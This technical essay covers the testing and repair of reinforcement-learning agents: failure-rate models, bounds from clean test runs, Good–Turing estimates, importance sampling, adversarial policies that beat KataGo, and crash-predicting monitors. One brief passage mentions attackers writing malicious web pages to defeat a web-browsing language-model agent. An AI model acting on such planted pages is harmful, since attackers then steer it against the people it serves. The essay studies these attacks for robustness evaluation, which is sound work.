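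Their model groups failures into regions, where a region is the set of inputs that one fix removes. Region i has a failure rate qᵢ, the chance that an ordinary input falls in it, and a detection rate dᵢ, the chance that a single test does. If the engineer completely fixes every region that testing hits, the expected failure rate after T tests is

E = Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ

In operational testing, the chance that a test hits failure region i (dᵢ) equals the chance that an input in real use does (qᵢ), so testing tends to find the most harmful regions first. Debug testing does better if it raises dᵢ for regions with a large qᵢ. If it mostly hits regions with a tiny qᵢ, the engineer fixes one real failure after another with almost no benefit, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare".

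In one of their examples, a program fails on one large region covering 1% of inputs and five small regions covering 0.1% each. A tester can run six tests and wants to cut the failure rate from 1.5% to 1%. A debug tester aims one test at each region, with a 50% chance of hitting each small one and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. Debug testing has a 97% chance of finding at least one region, compared with 9% for operational testing. But it has only a 4.1% chance of reaching the target, compared with 5.8% for operational testing, because the debug tester usually has to find all five small regions. Debug testing still gives a lower failure rate on average, 1.24% against 1.44%, so the better method depends on whether the tester cares about the average or the target.

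Which method is better can also depend on the number of tests. In another example, one region has a failure rate of 0.1% and 19 others have 0.01% each. Debug testing is good at finding the large region and very bad at finding the rest. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.226% with debug testing and 0.250% with operational testing. Operational testing catches up at about 1,300 tests, and after 10,000 it has reduced the rate to 0.07%, while the rate with debug testing remains at 0.19%.

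Frankl and colleagues also worked out how best to divide a fixed total detection rate among regions. With only one test, all of it should go to the largest region. As the number of tests grows, the best division becomes more even. This suggests that an engineer with time for one small repair should concentrate on the most common kind of fall, and that a diverse set of crashes becomes more useful for repair once the common kinds are gone.

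A fuzzer's guidance matters more when the simulator is slow. In Kang and colleagues' twelve-hour runs, random testing tried 444,764 walker terrains. That many tests would hit a weakness covering 0.001% of terrains an average of about 4.4 times, and would miss only about one of the 100 rare weaknesses in the example above. On the CARLA driving simulator, random testing managed only 2,377 tests, which would miss about 98 of the 100. So repairing weaknesses is the harder problem for the walker, but in CARLA finding them is hard too.

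The model assumes that each fix removes a whole region and breaks nothing. Fine-tuning meets neither condition. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that two programmers may fix the same failure with changes that remove different sets of failures. Two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed could do the same, so the regions of a neural network aren't fixed in advance.

### What clean tests can rule out

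Suppose an agent passes n random tests without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and after 20,000 it could be as high as 0.015%. If one test fails, the 3 in the formula for this bound becomes about 4.7. An engineer needs 30,000 tests without a failure to lower the bound to 0.01%, which takes under an hour on the walker but more than six days on CARLA at the speed of Kang and colleagues' runs.

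The bound holds only for the policy that was tested. Fine-tuning produces a different policy, so n resets to zero after every repair. The new count must also exclude any tests used in the repair.

### Estimating the failures that no test has found

When some tests do fail, the rarest failures give a clue to how many others remain. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of a rainforest, with each test like a trapped insect and each kind of behaviour like a species. If most of the species caught have turned up only once, the forest probably holds many more, but if every species has turned up dozens of times, the survey is probably almost complete.

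The Good–Turing estimate puts a number on this. If n random tests found f₁ kinds of failure exactly once, the probability that the next test reveals a new kind is about

U ≈ f₁/n

To see why, we can treat any one of the n tests as the last. It reveals a new kind of failure only if no other test found that kind, which is true of f₁ of the n tests.

We can check the formula on the walker with 102 weaknesses. In 100,000 random tests, each of the 100 rare weaknesses turns up once on average, but by chance about 37 never turn up, 37 turn up once and 26 turn up more than once. The 37 that turn up once give an estimate of 37/100,000, or 0.037%, which matches the share of terrains covered by the 37 that never turn up. This is also the failure rate that would remain if the engineer fixed everything the tests had found and broke nothing.

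A second round of 100,000 tests would again find about 63% of the remaining weaknesses, and repairing them would lower the failure rate to about 0.014%. But suppose each round of repairs also creates new weaknesses of the same size, which together cover 0.02% of terrains. The failure rate would then level off at about 0.03%, however many rounds the engineer ran. The theorem that repeated repair fixes every fault in finite time avoids this problem because it requires each repair to preserve all earlier fixes.

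The estimate depends on how we define a "kind" of failure. Random testing found 8,026 unique crashes in Kang and colleagues' 444,764 tests. If each crash counts as its own kind, nearly all kinds occurred only once, and the estimate is 1.8%, the same as the crash rate. If we use the 16 or so clusters of falls instead, and each has at least two members, the estimate is zero. Depending on the definition, the same data can therefore imply that almost every future crash will be new or that there is nothing left to find. An engineer should choose the groups before looking at the estimate, and make them narrow enough that one repair is likely to fix a whole group.

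Testers can put an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of crash by counting new behaviour, even if they haven't seen any failures. Every new kind of crash is also new behaviour, so the chance of a new kind of crash can't be higher than the chance of new behaviour. For an agent, the behaviour could be the cells of a grid that an episode passes through.

This can also push the Good–Turing estimate above 1, which is impossible for a probability. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary program in which, after 99 runs, four parts of the code have each been reached by only one run. Run 100 takes a rarely used path and raises that number to 1,021, so the estimate becomes 1,021/100, or 10.21. The same would happen with a walker that crossed an obstacle for the first time and passed through hundreds of new grid cells. Lee and Böhme instead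 count the runs that reached something no other run did, not everything those runs reached, which gives 3/100, or 3%, in the example.

In experiments on real programs, this reduced the error in the estimated chance of finding a new bug by a factor of 3 to 20. The estimates were still far too high, by a factor of about 50 for one program, because most new code doesn't contain a bug. Overestimating this chance is safer than underestimating it when deciding whether to stop testing, but an engineer can end up testing long after there is anything to find.

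### Why guided search breaks the estimates

Both formulas assume that every test is an independent draw from the same distribution. MDPFuzz builds new tests from old ones that earned little reward, so its tests are not independent, and their distribution changes whenever the fuzzer adds a seed. If it finds a rare weakness early, it may spend hours on small variations of that weakness, so a kind of fall that it found 500 times could be less common in ordinary use than one that it found once.

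Böhme tested how much this matters for ordinary software by running AFL, a guided fuzzer, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate, and the errors shrank as the number of tests grew. But in Lee and Böhme's later results for guided fuzzing, one existing estimator put the chance of reaching new code too low by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Another put it about 70 times too high, and their improved version was still about 30 times too high.

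Even a perfect estimate of this kind would apply only to the fuzzer's next test, not to the agent's next ordinary episode. QDFuzz produced crashes in 5.6% of its tests of a walker, while the same walker falls on 1.6% of random terrains. To convert one rate into the other, a tester would need to know how likely the fuzzer was to generate each test, and nobody knows that probability for tests produced by a long chain of mutations.

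The simplest remedy is the separate random sample from the retest protocol, which works well when failures are common enough to appear in it.

### Failures too rare for random testing

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Finding one fall by random testing took 77 hours on average. Even with as many episodes as training, random testing had a 6.5% chance of finding no falls.

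Uesato and colleagues also reran the start situations that had caused failures during training. For a typical humanoid agent, this found a failure after about 10,000 episodes, 11 times faster than random testing. For one of the five humanoid agents it found no failures, although that agent still fell from other starts. It also found none for any of the driving agents, where fewer than 20 of the recorded starts were valid test situations. The researchers explain that an agent can learn to handle the situations it trained on and still have other weaknesses.

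One method trains a neural network to predict how likely the agent is to fail from each starting condition. The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learns from weaker versions saved earlier in training. The tester draws many random starting conditions, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. The typical number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 110,000 to 33 for a simulated humanoid, and from 1,000 to 5 for a simulated racing car.

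Unlike ordinary fuzzing, this kind of search can also give an unbiased failure rate. The tester chooses how often to draw each start and corrects for it afterward, a technique called importance sampling:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xₜ)cₜ

Here cₜ is 1 if test t failed and 0 if it passed. The weight w(xₜ) is the normal probability of drawing start xₜ divided by the tester's probability of drawing it.

For example, suppose the network marks 2% of starts as risky, and the tester gives them half of 10,000 tests. A failure from a marked start has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and a failure from any other start has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. If 20 marked starts fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.04/10,000, or 0.008%. A single failure from an unmarked start would raise it to about 0.028%. Even if the network is poor, the estimate is right on average as long as every start that can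 cause a failure has some chance of being drawn. But the estimate from one run can be far too low if the network fails to mark the starts that lead to some kind of failure.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the best way to divide tests among starts is to give each start extra emphasis in proportion to the square root of its failure probability. A start that is 100 times as likely to cause a failure should therefore get only ten times the emphasis. With this method, they needed 15,000 humanoid episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

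The predictor could help an engineer choose between several repaired agents that show no failures in testing. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 had not failed by the end of random testing, so random testing could not rank them. The policy chosen with the predictor was more than three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing.

The predictor works only if the final agent fails much as earlier versions did. Pang and colleagues criticize the method because relying on training history limits its ability to find new kinds of crash. The problem could be worse after a repair, which may introduce failures that no earlier version had. Adding failures from partly repaired versions to the predictor's training data might help. Uesato and colleagues suggest that using an unguided sample alongside the weighted one would provide some protection if the predictor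 is wrong.

### From the simulator to the world

Every failure rate so far depends on how often the simulator produces each kind of terrain. Suppose the walker falls on 4% of terrains with a tall stump and 0.8% of the others. If a quarter of simulated terrains have a tall stump, its overall failure rate is 1.6%. If half the terrains in a real forest have one, the same walker would fail on 2.4% of them. An engineer who knows the real proportions can easily recalculate the rate, but Frankl and colleagues note that even a crude estimate of how people will use a program takes considerable effort.

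Reweighting can't correct a simulator's inaccurate physics. If the simulated ground is never slippery, no number of crash-free tests can show how the robot would handle wet leaves. Training on simulated crashes could even make the real robot perform worse if the repaired policy relies on grip that real ground doesn't provide. Kang and colleagues recommend testing in realistic conditions and warn that simplified environments may make fuzzing look more useful than it is.

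Real-world tests avoid these errors but are slow. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n rule, the company would need 300 million miles without a crash to show that its cars crash less than once per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 1,000 cars would have to drive day and night for almost 14 months, and start again after any change to the policy.

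A small number of real tests can still help check the simulator. If the simulator predicts a failure rate of 1% and a robot falls in 10 of its first 100 real runs, the simulator is missing something important. A hundred runs without a fall would be less informative, since they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. Testers can also vary the simulator's friction, weights and sensor noise, but this covers only the differences they think to include.

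### Opponents that adapt

A weakness that covers 0.001% of situations hardly matters if situations arise by chance, as they do when a robot walks over rough ground. But an opponent may search for weaknesses, and if it can find this one and steer the agent into it every time, the agent could lose every game. Fixing 99 of 100 such weaknesses may then only make the opponent search longer.

The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported that specially trained opponents could beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97% of games, even though those opponents lost to human amateurs. KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions like those it had been losing. This closely resembles starting a walker's training episodes from recorded crashes.

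*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. KataGo chooses moves by examining possible continuations, and plays better than any human when it examines about 64 positions per move. The table shows how often each version lost to opponents trained to beat it.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Training from known losing positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
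| The same version, against a different opponent | 4,096 | 65% |
| More losing positions added, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last round's opponent | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program, against a separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and opponent, with more search | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

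The defences worked against the opponents they were designed for. After training from the known losing positions, KataGo never lost to the original opponent. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that opponent further, using 8% of the computation used for the defence, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%.

The nine rounds are the closest test of whether repeated repair will eventually remove every weakness. In each round, an opponent learned to beat the current program, which then trained against that opponent in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest to preserve its general ability. The program learned to win more than 95% of games against each opponent it had trained on, and it kept its defences against earlier ones. It still lost 42% of games to the final opponent.

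Most of the successful attacks belonged to one broad family that human players can easily learn to recognise. The program seems to have learned separate responses to the examples instead of the general rule. For crash repair, this suggests that engineers should hold back whole groups of related crashes from training and test on those. If they hold back only individual crashes, near-copies may remain in the training set.

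The nine rounds did make the program harder to beat. The separately trained opponent won only 4% of games once the program examined 4,096 positions per move, whereas the original KataGo had lost 97% at that setting. Tseng and colleagues conclude that all three defences increase the computation needed for a successful attack. They also found that defending against a known opponent takes little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the opponents took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, so faster ways of finding varied attacks could make many more rounds practical. They suggest training against a whole population of strategies, or updating the program while opponents are still learning to beat it.

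These results don't predict how often a repaired walker will fall, because terrain doesn't change in response to a repair. They are more relevant to driving, where other road users react to the car, and to any agent that someone has a reason to defeat. For example, after developers retrain a web-browsing language-model agent on malicious pages that an automated search found, attackers can write different pages. The developers therefore need to run a new search against the retrained agent and measure how often it still fails.

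### Monitors trained on crashes

If some failures will always remain, an engineer can train a second network, called a monitor, to recognise them as they develop. The monitor takes the agent's observations and actions as input and raises an alarm when a crash seems likely. Training it doesn't change the agent's policy, so it can't cause regression faults.

Pang and colleagues built an early version of a crash detector that uses activity inside the agent's network, which differed between crashes and normal runs. Its area under the ROC curve was above 0.78, which means it would rate a random crash as more suspicious than a random normal case over 78% of the time.

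Kang and colleagues trained monitors for the walker on 3,000 recordings of 25 steps each. Of these recordings, 30% came from crashes and covered the last 25 steps before the fall. They trained one monitor on each fuzzer's crashes and tested it on crashes from all six fuzzers. Accuracy was above 95% in 21 of the 30 tests that used a different fuzzer's crashes, and the lowest was 93.2%. The monitors transferred between fuzzers much better than the repairs did. One likely reason is that a walker about to hit the ground looks much the same whatever caused the fall.

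Accuracy overstates how well the monitors detect crashes, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 70% of the time. The monitor trained on crashes from random testing was 93.2% accurate when tested on CureFuzz's crashes, and it raised a false alarm on 0.24% of normal recordings. If the test data also contained 30% crashes, the monitor missed about 22% of the crashes, and these misses made up nearly all of its errors. Under the same assumption, the monitor missed about 16% of crashes even in one of the tests where accuracy was above 95%.

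False alarms also add up over an episode. An episode of 300 steps contains 12 separate stretches of 25 steps, so a false-alarm rate of 0.24% per stretch becomes about 2.8% per episode. In 1,000 ordinary episodes with 16 falls, a monitor that recognised 80% of the falls would raise about 13 correct alarms and 28 false ones. Kang and colleagues measured false-alarm rates as high as 5.16%, and a monitor with that rate would interrupt almost half of all successful episodes.

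The most serious limitation is that recordings of the last steps before a crash may begin after the fault that caused it. In the earlier example, the walker misplaces a foot at step 150 and hits the ground at step 180, so the last 25 steps before the fall, 155 to 179, all come after the fault. A monitor could recognise every one of these recordings and still always warn too late to prevent a fall. Its warning might let a robot protect itself before impact, or a car brake and crash at a lower speed. To find out whether a monitor can warn early enough to prevent crashes, testers should train and test it on recordings that end 25, 50 or 100 steps before the crash, and report how much warning it gives.

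The engineer also has to decide what the agent does when the alarm sounds, such as stopping or handing control to a second policy. That response can fail, so the calculation for a repair applies here too. Suppose the monitor recognises 80% of the walker's falls and the response prevents half of those. This lowers the 1.6% failure rate by 0.64 percentage points. If one in ten false alarms causes a fall, that adds back 0.28 points, and the final rate is 1.24%.
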